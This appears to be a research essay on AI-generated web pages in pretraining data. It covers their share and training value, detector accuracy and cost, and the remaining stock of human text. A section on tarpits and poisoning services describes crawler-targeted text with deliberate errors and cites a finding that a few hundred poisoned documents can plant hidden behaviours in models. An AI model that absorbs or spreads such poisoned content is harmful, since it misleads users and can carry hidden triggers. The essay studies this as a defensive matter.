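Visokay and colleagues estimate that the odds of a page being AI-written multiplied by about 2.6 a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by about 1.8 a year after that. The share of AI-written pages left after detection depends on these odds. Even at the slower pace, a detector's miss rate would have had to fall by about 45% a year to keep that share from rising in the newest crawl.

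## Whether AI-written pages make worse training data

The harm from a rising AI-written share depends on how much a model learns from an AI-written page compared with the human-written page it could have read instead. Let *v* be the training value of an AI-written word relative to a human-written one, and *s* the AI-written share of all words. A corpus of *N* words is then worth as much as

*N* × [1 − *s*(1 − *v*)]

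human-written words. In the newest crawl, *s* is about 28%. If AI-written pages taught half as much as human-written ones (*v* = 0.5), the crawl would be worth 86% of its size. If they taught nothing, it would be worth 72%, and a developer would need about 1.4 times as much text, and the compute to read it, for the same result. That loss is smaller than the gain from the first good learned filters, which cut the compute needed by a factor of two or three. At today's share, the loss could be much larger only if AI-written pages taught models things that are wrong, which would make *v* negative.

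### What AI-written pages are like

Dolezal and colleagues tested six common complaints about AI text, using English pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They calculated a measure of each complaint for 33 monthly samples and checked whether it correlated with the sample's AI score, which counts both AI-generated and AI-assisted text. In the table, *p* is the chance of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the measure and the AI score were unrelated.

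| Complaint | Monthly measure | Correlation with AI score | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas are getting narrower | Similarity in meaning between pairs of pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Writing is getting artificially cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| False statements are getting more common | Share of checked claims that evidence refuted | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Pages link to fewer sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
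| Pages are getting longer and emptier | How far the text compresses | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Writing styles are converging | Similarity in style between pairs of pages | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Most of the American adults surveyed believed all six complaints, but only the first two correlations were statistically significant. Both remain significant after correcting for running six tests. But anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 would also correlate with the AI score, so direct comparisons between pages are more informative. Pages the detector flagged were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than unflagged pages, and their average score for positive tone was about twice as high (0.70 against 0.34).

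The narrowing is real but small. On a scale where identical pages score 1, flagged pages averaged 0.070 and unflagged pages 0.053, so even two AI-written pages usually have little in common. If an AI-written page and a human-written one are as different as two human-written ones, an AI-written share of 35% would raise the average similarity of the whole collection by only about 4%. Flagged pages may be more alike partly because they cover similar commercial subjects. A detector is also more likely to miss AI-written pages that don't sound like a chatbot, which would make the flagged ones look more uniform than AI writing in general.

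The result on factual accuracy is much weaker than it sounds, because the sample was small. Dolezal and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini extract up to five checkable claims from each page. Fifty recruited annotators then looked for evidence on five articles each, which gives at most 250 articles, or fewer than 40 claims a month. If 5% of claims on human-written pages and 10% on AI-written pages were false, an AI-written share of 35% would raise the overall error rate from 5% to 6.75%. The study would probably miss that increase, since the random error in each month's figure would be about 3.5 points either way. The result is some evidence against a large increase in false claims, but AI-written pages could still be twice as error-prone as human-written ones.

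The finding on style is also tentative, because the paper describes its measure in one place as a comparison of style embeddings and in another as the overlap in three-letter sequences. Overlap in three-letter sequences is a crude guide to a writer's voice.

### Training on recent crawls

*FineWeb*, the 2024 web article in which Penedo's team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, presented its dataset, describes an early training test. For each of 96 crawls, the team applied basic filtering and deduplication, then trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on separate random samples of 27 billion tokens. Some crawls produced much better models than others, and the team could not find out why.

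The last few crawls did well, so the team wondered whether chatbot text was helping. They counted how often seven phrases that ChatGPT often uses, including "delve" and "rich tapestry", appeared in each crawl. The phrases were about equally common in every crawl until early 2023 and then became much more frequent. The team concluded that AI-written text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even help, but that the results could differ for much larger training runs.

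This test could not have detected moderate harm. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues estimated imply that roughly a tenth of English pages were AI-written in early 2024. If the models had learned nothing from those pages, about 2.7 billion of each model's 27 billion training tokens would have been wasted. Unexplained differences between crawls could easily hide a loss that small. The AI-written share of English pages is now about three times as high.

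A better test would use a detector to sort the pages of one recent crawl into AI-written and human-written groups, match the groups by subject and length, and train identical models on different mixtures of the two. Testing the models on unseen human writing would show whether they learn less from the AI-written pages, and asking them about recent events would show whether they learn errors from those pages. The test would still cover only the AI-written text that a detector can recognise.

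*SynthSentry* reports a much smaller check, in which researchers fine-tuned models on contaminated text and found no loss of accuracy from the contamination. They generated that text themselves or wrote it from templates, so the result is weak evidence about scraped pages. They also found that removing more text than was contaminated risked making the models worse.

### Training on text made for the purpose

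In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) varied the share of AI-written text in the training data. They trained more than 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Each model was trained from scratch in a single round, so the results don't cover model collapse over several generations.

The human-written part of the mix was unfiltered Common Crawl text. The rest came from Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, which rewrote crawled pages or wrote new textbook chapters from keywords. The researchers measured each model's loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 other kinds of English text. The table compares models with a billion parameters with one trained on Common Crawl alone.

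| AI-written text | One third of the mix | Two thirds | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten web pages | Clearly better | Clearly better | About the same |
| New textbook chapters | Better after about 20 billion tokens | Worse | Clearly worse |

Models trained on one-third rewritten text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster in the longer training runs. In a finer search, the best share of pages rewritten in clear, encyclopedic prose was about 30%. This figure is rough because the shares listed for the search jump from 20% to 50%. For textbook chapters, the best share was often below 5% in the smaller runs and rose with scale.

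These results show that *v* changes with the share of rewritten pages in the training data. Up to a share of about 30%, each additional rewritten page was more useful for training than the web page it replaced, and beyond that it was less useful. For textbook chapters in small training runs, the turning point came at a very low share.

Kang and colleagues found that a high share of AI-written pages harmed larger models more than smaller ones. This seems to contradict Mohri and colleagues' finding that junk harms larger models less, but they added junk to a fixed set of ordinary pages, so the model still trained on all the good text. Kang and colleagues held the total fixed, so every AI-written page replaced a human-written one.

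Unfiltered web text is a weak baseline, however, and rewriting it is partly a way of cleaning it. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used stronger baselines. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. Models trained only on FineWeb's most educational pages scored 11.8, and models trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 13.8. Models trained on an equal mix of those educational pages and AI-rewritten versions of them scored 13.1 when the rewrites were Wikipedia-style prose, 14.8 when they were tables and 15.3 when they were maths problems.

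Rewriting made even poor pages useful for training. A model trained only on FineWeb's least educational pages scored 8.8. One trained on an equal mix of good pages and rewritten poor pages scored 13.0, higher than one trained on good pages alone. By this measure, adding rewritten poor pages helped more than adding more good human writing.

Part of that gain comes from the kind of test used. Tables and maths problems resemble exam questions, and Niklaus and colleagues warn that data can match a benchmark's format without being better in general. Models trained on tables improved by 18.7 points on a reading-comprehension test but got worse at choosing sensible endings for everyday scenes. Models trained only on rewritten text did worse than those also trained on web pages, mostly because they were worse at this kind of common-sense reasoning.

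The choice of test may also explain why the two studies disagree about the best mix. Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores with 60% to 80% AI-written text, at least twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. Kang and colleagues tested how well models predict ordinary prose, where training on exercises helps less.

### Why scraped AI text may be worth less

A rewritten page can carry over the facts in its source. When a site owner gives a chatbot a topic and publishes the result, the article contains only what was in the prompt and what the model had already learned. Of the texts that Kang and colleagues tested, the textbook chapters most resemble such an article, and they were the least useful. But some AI-written pages begin with a person's own notes, measurements or experience, which a chatbot tidies up, so they are closer to the rewritten pages. The average value of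 *v* depends on the mix of these two kinds of AI-written page, which most estimates of the AI-written share don't measure because they count both together.

Variety in the generated text also matters. Niklaus and colleagues compared maths problems written by two small models, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2. In a sample of 1,000 outputs from each, Qwen 3 always supplied both a problem and a solution, while SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68% of the time. Yet across the four new formats they tested, models trained on SmolLM2's text scored higher, at 16.6 against 14.5. The researchers attribute this to repetition in Qwen 3's text. In the same samples, 115 of Qwen 3's outputs opened with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. SmolLM2's training had included rewriting exercises, which may also have helped.

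A developer can fix such repetition by changing the prompt. But on the web, nobody coordinates the thousands of publishers asking similar chatbots for similar articles, and a single publisher can reuse one prompt for a whole site. One would expect these conditions to produce the greater similarity that Dolezal and colleagues measured.

A developer also controls how much purpose-made text goes into the training data, and can keep the original page alongside the rewritten one. In a crawl, the AI-written share varies by subject. Kang's 30% is an average for a whole corpus, and in a crawl with that average, nearly every recent page on some subjects could still be AI-written.

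Better chatbots won't necessarily close the gap between AI-written and human-written pages as training data. Kang and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B was no better at rewriting pages for training than the 8B version, and Niklaus and colleagues saw little consistent benefit from models above a billion parameters. But both studies tested rewriting, where the source supplies the facts. An article written from a prompt alone relies on the model's own knowledge, so a more knowledgeable model should at least make fewer mistakes.

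Scraped AI text could also help models score better on benchmarks. Chatbots often write lists, tutorials and answers to frequently asked questions, which are close to the formats that raised benchmark scores. This may be one reason the last crawls in Hugging Face's test did so well. If so, developers who judge their data only by benchmarks could see scores rise while their models lose some of the variety of human writing.

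For ordinary AI-written pages, *v* is probably positive but below one. This is a judgement from indirect evidence, because the controlled experiments used text that researchers had generated and the test on real crawls was too weak to detect a moderate loss. A value in that range implies a modest loss of general ability at today's shares of AI-written pages. It does not settle whether these pages spread false claims about subjects that few people write about.

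### Pages built to waste time or mislead

Developers can learn little from estimates of average quality about pages that someone has made bad on purpose. Some website owners use tarpits, programs that trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages to waste its time. Others send crawlers to a poisoning service, which supplies text and code that look normal but contain deliberate errors.

*Anti-AI in the Wild*, published in November 2026, traces where the output of such tools ends up. In the six crawls from January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites that Reddit users had publicised and another 4,353 from two sites run by the developer of one tarpit. Six crawls hold about 12 billion pages, so these documents make up roughly one page in 2.5 million. The true number is certainly higher, because the researchers checked only sites they knew about.

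They then ran the archived pages through a reproduction of FineWeb's pipeline. It kept 3.0% of the pages from Nepenthes, a tarpit that strings together plausible word sequences from real prose. It kept 8.7% of the pages in a raw crawl sample, of which only 28% were in English. Since the pipeline selects English text, it must have kept about 31% of the English pages, so an ordinary English page was about ten times as likely to survive as a Nepenthes page.

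The two crawls the researchers searched had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in total. Only one gibberish page is known to be in the released FineWeb dataset, which is consistent with the 3.0% rate, since 3.0% of 36 is about one.

The filters did far worse against a tarpit that a blogger built. The same pipeline kept 69.1% of the tarpit's archived pages, more than twice the rate for ordinary English pages, so filtering would have increased the tarpit's share of the corpus. C4's pipeline, an older set of rules, kept 63.6%. Only the removal of near-copies and DCLM-Baseline's learned classifier rejected any of the tarpit's pages.

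Gibberish does limited harm to large models, but fluent errors could be more damaging. Researchers collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, a poisoning service, and checked 322 documents by hand. They found false facts, broken logic or misused programming tools in 68% of them. A reproduction of StarCoder2's pipeline for filtering code kept 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. Pipelines for filtering prose kept between 0.1% (DCLM-Baseline) and 50.8% (C4) of the service's prose, but none of the filters removed it because of its errors. The FineWeb-Edu classifier scored this prose slightly higher on average than ordinary FineWeb pages.

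Language models aren't yet a reliable substitute for people in finding the errors. Three human annotators agreed with one another at 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Six language models given the same instructions scored between 0.16 and 0.57 for agreement with the human verdicts.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* found only 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own feed in Common Crawl. The researchers did not train a model on them, so their effect on real models is unknown. But even a small number may do harm, since a 2025 study by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, cited in the paper, found that a few hundred poisoned documents can plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes.

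For poisoned pages, the share left after filtering is the wrong measure of safety. If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their proportion, a filter that removes 97% of them may still leave enough to do harm, and adding more human-written text may not dilute the effect. Checking a page's source can help more than judging its text. All three publicised sites appeared in public Reddit posts, so a developer could have blocked them without analysing their pages.

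## How well models and detectors recognise AI-written text

Ordinary blogs and businesses publish most AI-written pages, and blocking known bad sites doesn't remove these. To filter them out, a developer has to recognise AI writing from the text itself. The best detectors improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, but they cost too much to run on a whole crawl. Cheaper ones can fail suddenly when a new language model comes out.

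### How detectors work

Statistical detectors measure how predictable a text is. Language models favour words that are likely to follow the ones before, so their output usually has lower perplexity than human writing. Perplexity alone is a poor test, though, because a page on an unusual subject has high perplexity whoever wrote it. Binoculars, an open statistical detector, corrects for this with a second language model:

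score = log(perplexity) / log(cross-perplexity)

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text's actual words are under one model, and cross-perplexity measures how unlikely one model's predicted words are under a second model. Binoculars divides the first by the second, and a low score suggests that AI wrote the text. An unusual subject raises both measures, so its effect largely cancels out. Binoculars needs no examples of AI writing, but it works only if chatbots' text stays unusually predictable to its two small models, and the standard pair dates from 2023.

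A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of human and AI writing. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) described how their company, Pangram, reduced false positives. They found human-written texts that their classifier had wrongly flagged as AI-written, had a language model write a counterpart to each, and trained the classifier further on both. The two texts share a subject and format, so the classifier has to learn differences in the writing itself.

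Pangram says its 2026 model, Pangram 4, catches 99.66% of AI text and wrongly flags about one human-written document in 24,000, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The open version that Visokay and colleagues ran on millions of web pages is much smaller, with 3 billion parameters.

Anyone can also ask a general-purpose language model who wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked models for evidence, with quotations from the text, and for an estimate of how much of the prose AI produced. They counted an estimate of half or more as a verdict of AI authorship.

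### Progress since 2024

Chatbots used to be little better than chance at recognising AI-written text. Desai and colleagues tested 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026 on 860 documents, including essays, news, fiction and web text. Their score gives equal weight to human and AI prose, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4o (2024) scored 55%, GPT-5.2 (2025) scored 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) scored 94%.

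Sixty-one of the models also had scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. These scores had a correlation of 0.94 with detection accuracy. Models therefore seem to get better at detection as their general ability improves, without being trained for it.

On a larger set of 36,427 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English documents. Pangram flagged none, so its true error rate on such documents is probably below 0.03%. One co-author of the study works at Pangram, but the finding that general-purpose models do just as well hardly favours the company.

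On 200 stories that people published or models generated after the detectors' training data ended, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the fiction in the main set. Memorising benchmarks therefore doesn't explain the detectors' high scores.

The near-zero false positive rate may not hold on ordinary web pages. For that test, Desai and colleagues excluded non-English text and supposedly human-written documents whose origin they doubted, such as machine-translated spam and old web snippets with AI-written summaries attached. Web crawls contain many such pages. Gemini 4 Carbon also flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram judged to be human-written, about fifty times its rate on the older documents, though some of the flagged articles may be AI-written.

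Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, measured the progress of detectors and writers separately. They had 15 models write 1,000 short texts each, then asked every model to judge all of these texts and 1,000 human-written ones. They grouped the models into three generations by release date.

| Models used as detectors | Missed text by 2023 to early 2024 models | Missed text by 2024–25 models | Missed text by 2026 models | Human text wrongly flagged | Mean accuracy |
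|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% | 52.0% |
| 2024–25 | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% | 60.5% |
| 2026 | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% | 93.7% |

The oldest models labelled almost all text as human. The middle generation recognised more of the AI text but also mislabelled over a third of the human text as AI. Only the 2026 models did well on both kinds of text, with average accuracy ranging from about 84% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 99% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models had no consistent advantage in recognising their own writing.

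Text from newer models is harder to detect. The 2026 models missed about twice as much text from their own generation as from earlier ones. But detection improved faster than the text became harder to detect. Models' miss rate on text from their own generation fell from 84% to 40% to 13% over three generations. If the last two generations are about a year and a half apart, the miss rate roughly halved each year. That is slightly faster than the 45% annual fall needed to offset the recent growth of AI-written text in new crawls, though a rate based on two generations is only a rough guide.

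### What happens when a new model comes out

These averages hide sudden failures in trained classifiers. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained small classifiers on the originals and rewrites, and set each one to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts. When the training and test rewrites came from the same model, the classifiers caught a median of 99.9% of the test rewrites.

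A new model's text reaches the web before anyone has trained a detector on it, so Nakajima and Mizuno also trained classifiers only on earlier models from the same company. These classifiers caught at least 85% of the rewrites by 18 of 20 new models, but only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a later open model from Meta. A classifier trained on GPT-4 and never updated caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI model.

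Detectors trained on newer models can also miss text from older ones. Classifiers trained on the three latest OpenAI models detected at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A web crawl contains pages from every generation of chatbot, so a developer can't simply replace an old detector with a new one.

Changes in vocabulary seem to explain much of this. Nakajima and Mizuno compared the word frequencies *P* and *Q* of each pair of models using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

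JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ *D*(*P*‖*M*) + ½ *D*(*Q*‖*M*)

Here *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and *D*(*P*‖*M*) measures how poorly *M* approximates *P*. The result is 0 for identical word frequencies and 1 for two vocabularies with no words in common. The higher it was for a pair of models, the worse a detector trained on one tended to do on the other (rank correlation −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary. A developer could run this comparison on a sample of a new model's output to learn early whether the detector needs retraining.

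Retraining fixes most of the problem, but trying to cover every model at once leads to more false positives or missed rewrites. When the researchers ran all 23 classifiers and flagged any abstract that at least one of them flagged, they caught at least 98.6% of every model's rewrites but also wrongly flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts. If the classifiers' mistakes had been independent, that figure would have been 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%. A single classifier trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human-written abstracts, but it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though some of them were in its training data.

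A detector that wrongly flags one in eight human authors is probably too inaccurate for a journal to use as grounds for accusing anyone. A developer choosing training text might accept that error rate, because ordinary quality filters already discard most human-written pages.

Pangram 3.3.2, the commercial detector in the study, flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, but the share of rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. The company retired that version in September 2026, and Nakajima and Mizuno did not test its successor.

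Binoculars and three other free detectors, used without retraining, missed more than two thirds of each model's rewrites. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) found a similar weakness on passages written for scientific papers. With its threshold set to flag 0.1% of human text, Binoculars caught 10% of the prose by open models and 0.2% of the prose by leading commercial ones. Open-source tools can also misclassify human-written text as AI-written, and did so for up to 78% of it in the tests summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025).

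It is unclear whether prompted frontier models would fail at the same points as trained classifiers. In a related test, Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 which company's model had written a text. It named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, including two models released after it, but for only 20% of texts by models from eight other companies.

### Text that detectors miss

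Benchmark scores can be misleadingly high. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 30 measurable features of writing, such as vocabulary size and repetition. On one benchmark, the best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.97, but accuracy dropped substantially on other kinds of text and on writing by other models. The features that mattered most also differed between benchmarks. Much of the human writing in the first benchmark came from old fiction, so a classifier could score well partly by distinguishing old prose from modern prose.

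Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors in 2026. Each missed at most 1% of the text that models wrote from a plain prompt, but the detectors missed 10% to 18% when models wrote in a style other than their own.

Nobody knows for certain which real articles were written by AI, but detectors can be compared with one another. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran a second commercial detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles that Pangram had already judged. GPTZero agreed on 490 of the 500 that Pangram called human but on only 392 of the 500 that Pangram called AI. For each of the other 108, either Pangram wrongly flagged the article or GPTZero missed the AI text.

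Detectors' accuracy depends heavily on the language of the text. On a non-English benchmark, Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 detected 71% of AI-generated text, the open Pangram 36% and Binoculars 15%. More than a third of the pages in their sample with enough text to test contained no English. Over half of those pages were in languages that none of their test sets covered, so the detectors' accuracy on them is unknown.

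Machine translation further complicates detection, because a person may have written the original. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 puts AI translations outside the detector's scope. For an earlier version, Pangram reported slightly more false positives on human-written text that had been through Google Translate.

Detectors also have difficulty with technical material. Huang and colleagues had models rewrite passages of mathematics papers and gave Pangram 4 the text extracted from the resulting PDFs. At its default setting, Pangram caught 69% of the prose and 32% of the proofs by leading commercial models. When the researchers adjusted the threshold to flag 0.1% of human text, it caught 87% of the prose and 66% of the proofs.

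Much of the loss therefore came from a very strict default setting, which suits a product that people use to judge authors. A developer filtering a crawl could choose a looser setting. A detector that Huang and colleagues trained on mathematics papers caught 88% of the proofs, and one that worked from images of the pages caught 92%. Formatting is useful evidence, but web pipelines usually remove it before filtering.

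Models and detectors also commonly miss AI-edited text. Desai and colleagues included documents in which a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly labelled the prose as AI in 81% of these, compared with 96.5% of fully AI-generated documents. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, did so in 62%. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) gives one reason in its title. But some of the edits were tiny, with a median of 2% of words changed in the lightest version of one dataset. Missing those pages does little harm, because they are still almost entirely human-written.

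For training data, it may be more useful to know who supplied the content than who chose the words. Statistical detectors are poorly suited to identifying who supplied the content. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) tests a new detector on AI-generated texts and on human drafts that models had edited to different degrees or not at all. With the threshold set to flag 5% of the human drafts, the detector caught 79% of the AI-generated texts when the drafts were unedited, but only 52% when the drafts were heavily edited.

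Frontier models do much better. When Desai and colleagues asked who had come up with a document's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 was right 97% of the time, and 99% of the time for documents with human ideas and AI prose. A developer could use such judgments to keep a mechanic's repair notes that a chatbot tidied up and discard an article that a chatbot wrote from a one-line prompt.

### How close the theoretical limit is

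No detector can separate two kinds of text that are exactly alike. Suppose human writing and AI writing each follow a probability distribution over possible texts. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of texts. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its sensitivity *d* and false positive rate *f* must satisfy

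*d* − *f* ≤ TV

No detector can do better than guessing if the total variation distance between the distributions of human and AI text is zero, meaning the two are identical. At a distance of 0.5, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 51% of AI texts.

Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, describe a dispute over what such limits imply. Some researchers argue that perfect detection is mathematically impossible. Others reply that detection stays possible unless human and AI text have identical distributions, but requires more text as the distributions get closer. Both can be right, because small differences add up over a long text.

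If a turn of phrase appears in 20% of human sentences and 30% of AI sentences, a single sentence is weak evidence of who or what wrote it. In 100 sentences, the phrase would appear about 20 times in human text and 30 times in AI text, and a cut-off of 25 would misclassify roughly one text in eight. With 400 sentences and a cut-off of 100, the error rate would be about 1%. Halving the difference between the two frequencies roughly quadruples the amount of text needed. This calculation assumes that sentences are independent, which they aren't, but it shows why short comments are harder to judge than long articles and why it helps to judge many pages from one site together.

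Today's ordinary AI text is far from this limit. Gemini 4 Carbon's 97% sensitivity and 0.01% false positive rate imply a total variation distance (TV) of at least about 0.97 between the human and AI documents in that test. Claude Opus 5.5 can even tell texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models apart with 98% accuracy.

Classifiers trained only on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, but one trained on Muse-Glimmer itself caught 97.4% with the same 1% false positive setting. The older classifiers failed because they had not learned differences that were present in the text, so the limit didn't cause this failure either.

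The gap may still narrow. Geng and Poibeau point out that people pick up habits from chatbots, so human writing is changing too. They also note that researchers have no agreed definition of AI-generated text, so there is no single distribution to measure. A heavily edited draft has no clear author for a detector to identify.

Developers would have no reason to remove AI text that matched human text in every respect, including its factual accuracy and range of subjects. A page that matches human writing in style but gets its facts wrong is more worrying, because neither Binoculars nor a classifier trained on style can identify it by its errors.

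Watermarks offer a way round the limit, because they add a hidden statistical signal to text as a model generates it. Claude now adds one, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. But Yuan and colleagues found that most of the 15 models they studied had no watermark enabled. A crawl filter would also need each company's key or official detector, and it could not identify the unmarked AI text already online.

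### The cost of screening a crawl

Desai and colleagues put the cost of detection with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at $27 per 1,000 documents averaging 751 words. Pangram 4.1 would cost $376 at its standard price.

Suppose a developer collects 3 to 5 billion new pages a month, somewhat more than Common Crawl does. Checking them all would cost $81 million to $135 million a month with GPT-6.1 Sol, at $27 per 1,000 pages, and $1.1 billion to $1.9 billion a month with Pangram. Shorter pages and bulk discounts would reduce these costs, but even a tenth of the GPT-6.1 Sol cost is about $100 million to $160 million a year.

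If a developer used GPT-6.1 Sol to check only the pages that survive the other filters, which was one page in eighty in *Olmo 3*, the cost would fall to about $1.0 million to $1.7 million a month. But a quality filter that favours chatbot-like writing could already have discarded many of the human-written pages the developer wanted to keep.

A filter that reads the whole crawl therefore has to be a small model. Developers can build one by distillation, training it on a large model's labels as they do for quality filters. Labelling a million pages with GPT-6.1 Sol would cost $27,000. If the small model were as fast as the open Pangram, which handles about 30 texts a second, filtering 3 to 5 billion pages a month would take 28,000 to 46,000 hours of computing. At an assumed $3 an hour, this would cost $83,000 to $138,000, roughly a thousandth of the cost of using GPT-6.1 Sol directly.

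Visokay and colleagues provide the closest guide to the loss of accuracy, having run Pangram 4 and the open Pangram, a smaller related model, on the same texts. The open model missed 28% of the AI text in the English benchmark. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI text that the open model missed and 4% of what the open model caught, which works out to about 13% of all the AI text.

| Measure | Pangram 4 | Open Pangram |
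|---|---|---|
| English AI text caught | about 87% | 72% |
| Non-English AI text caught | 71% | 36% |
| Pages from before 2022 wrongly flagged | 2 of 20,100 | 1,593 of 20,100 |
| AI-written share left in the newest English-only pages | about 6% | about 12% |

The last row applies the residual-share formula to a starting share of 32.8%, using the open model's 4.5% false positive rate on English-only pages. The small model leaves about twice as much AI-written text and discards far more human writing. The benchmark texts came mostly from models released around 2023, so both detectors may do worse on text from current models.

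Small size is only part of the reason. Nakajima and Mizuno's classifiers had 125 million parameters, yet they were nearly perfect on abstracts rewritten by a model whose output they had been trained on. A small model can learn to recognise one kind of text from a few language models very well, but a crawl filter has to handle every subject, many languages and every chatbot released since 2022.

Retraining the filter frequently would recover some of the loss. A developer could have a frontier model label a fresh sample of each crawl, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars, and use the labels to update the small filter before a new chatbot's pages become common. This works only if the frontier model recognises the new chatbot's writing. In Yuan and colleagues' test, the 2026 models missed 13.4% of text from their own generation, and a filter trained on their labels would learn to let similar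 text through.

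## How much human-written text remains available

The more human-written text a developer can collect, the more strictly it can filter. A developer that needs 10 trillion tokens and can collect 1,000 trillion can discard 99% of the pages, including any that seem AI-written. One that can collect only 15 trillion has to keep most of the doubtful pages or train on the good ones several times. Filtering out a human-written page by mistake is therefore a much greater loss for the second developer, because the page is hard to replace.

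### Estimating the stock

The most widely cited estimate comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its paper *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

They started from the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list. They estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages. Common Crawl's archive suggests that an average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Multiplying these out gives

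250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The paper's simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each input, gives 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Most of that text is not worth training on. Based on earlier filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. They also estimated that training on the same text repeatedly could multiply its value by up to five. A fifth of 510 trillion is only about 100 trillion distinct tokens, and tripling that to account for repetition gives the headline figure of roughly 300 trillion.

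The estimate also covers far more text than most developers can reach. The paper estimates that Common Crawl contains 130 trillion tokens, about a quarter of the indexed web. After the same adjustments, a developer relying on Common Crawl alone would have the equivalent of about 80 trillion tokens.

### When demand would catch up

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways and gave each equal weight. One projection extends the past growth of training sets, which was about 2.4-fold a year for notable language models. The other starts from the expected growth in training compute. A compute-optimal model, meaning the best one for a given amount of training compute, reads about 20 tokens for each of its parameters. Since compute *C* is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, the number of tokens it needs is

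*D* = √(20 × *C* / 6)

A hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text. In the combined projection, demand for training text most likely reaches the available stock of human-written text in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. A training run that used the whole stock would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The date comes sooner if developers overtrain, which means giving a model fewer parameters and more text than is compute-optimal. For the same training compute, an overtrained model performs somewhat worse but costs less to run because it is smaller. Meta's Llama 3 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 per parameter, about ten times the compute-optimal ratio. If compute is fixed, multiplying the ratio by *k* multiplies the text needed by √*k*. Fivefold overtraining takes 2.2 times as much text and brings the median date forward to 2027. Hundredfold overtraining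 takes ten times as much and would have used up the stock by 2025.

### The forecast for 2024

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), an earlier Epoch AI forecast, predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026, most likely in 2024, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. It estimated the high-quality stock at about 10 trillion tokens. The predicted date for high-quality text has now passed, and in September 2024 Alibaba released models trained on 18 trillion tokens.

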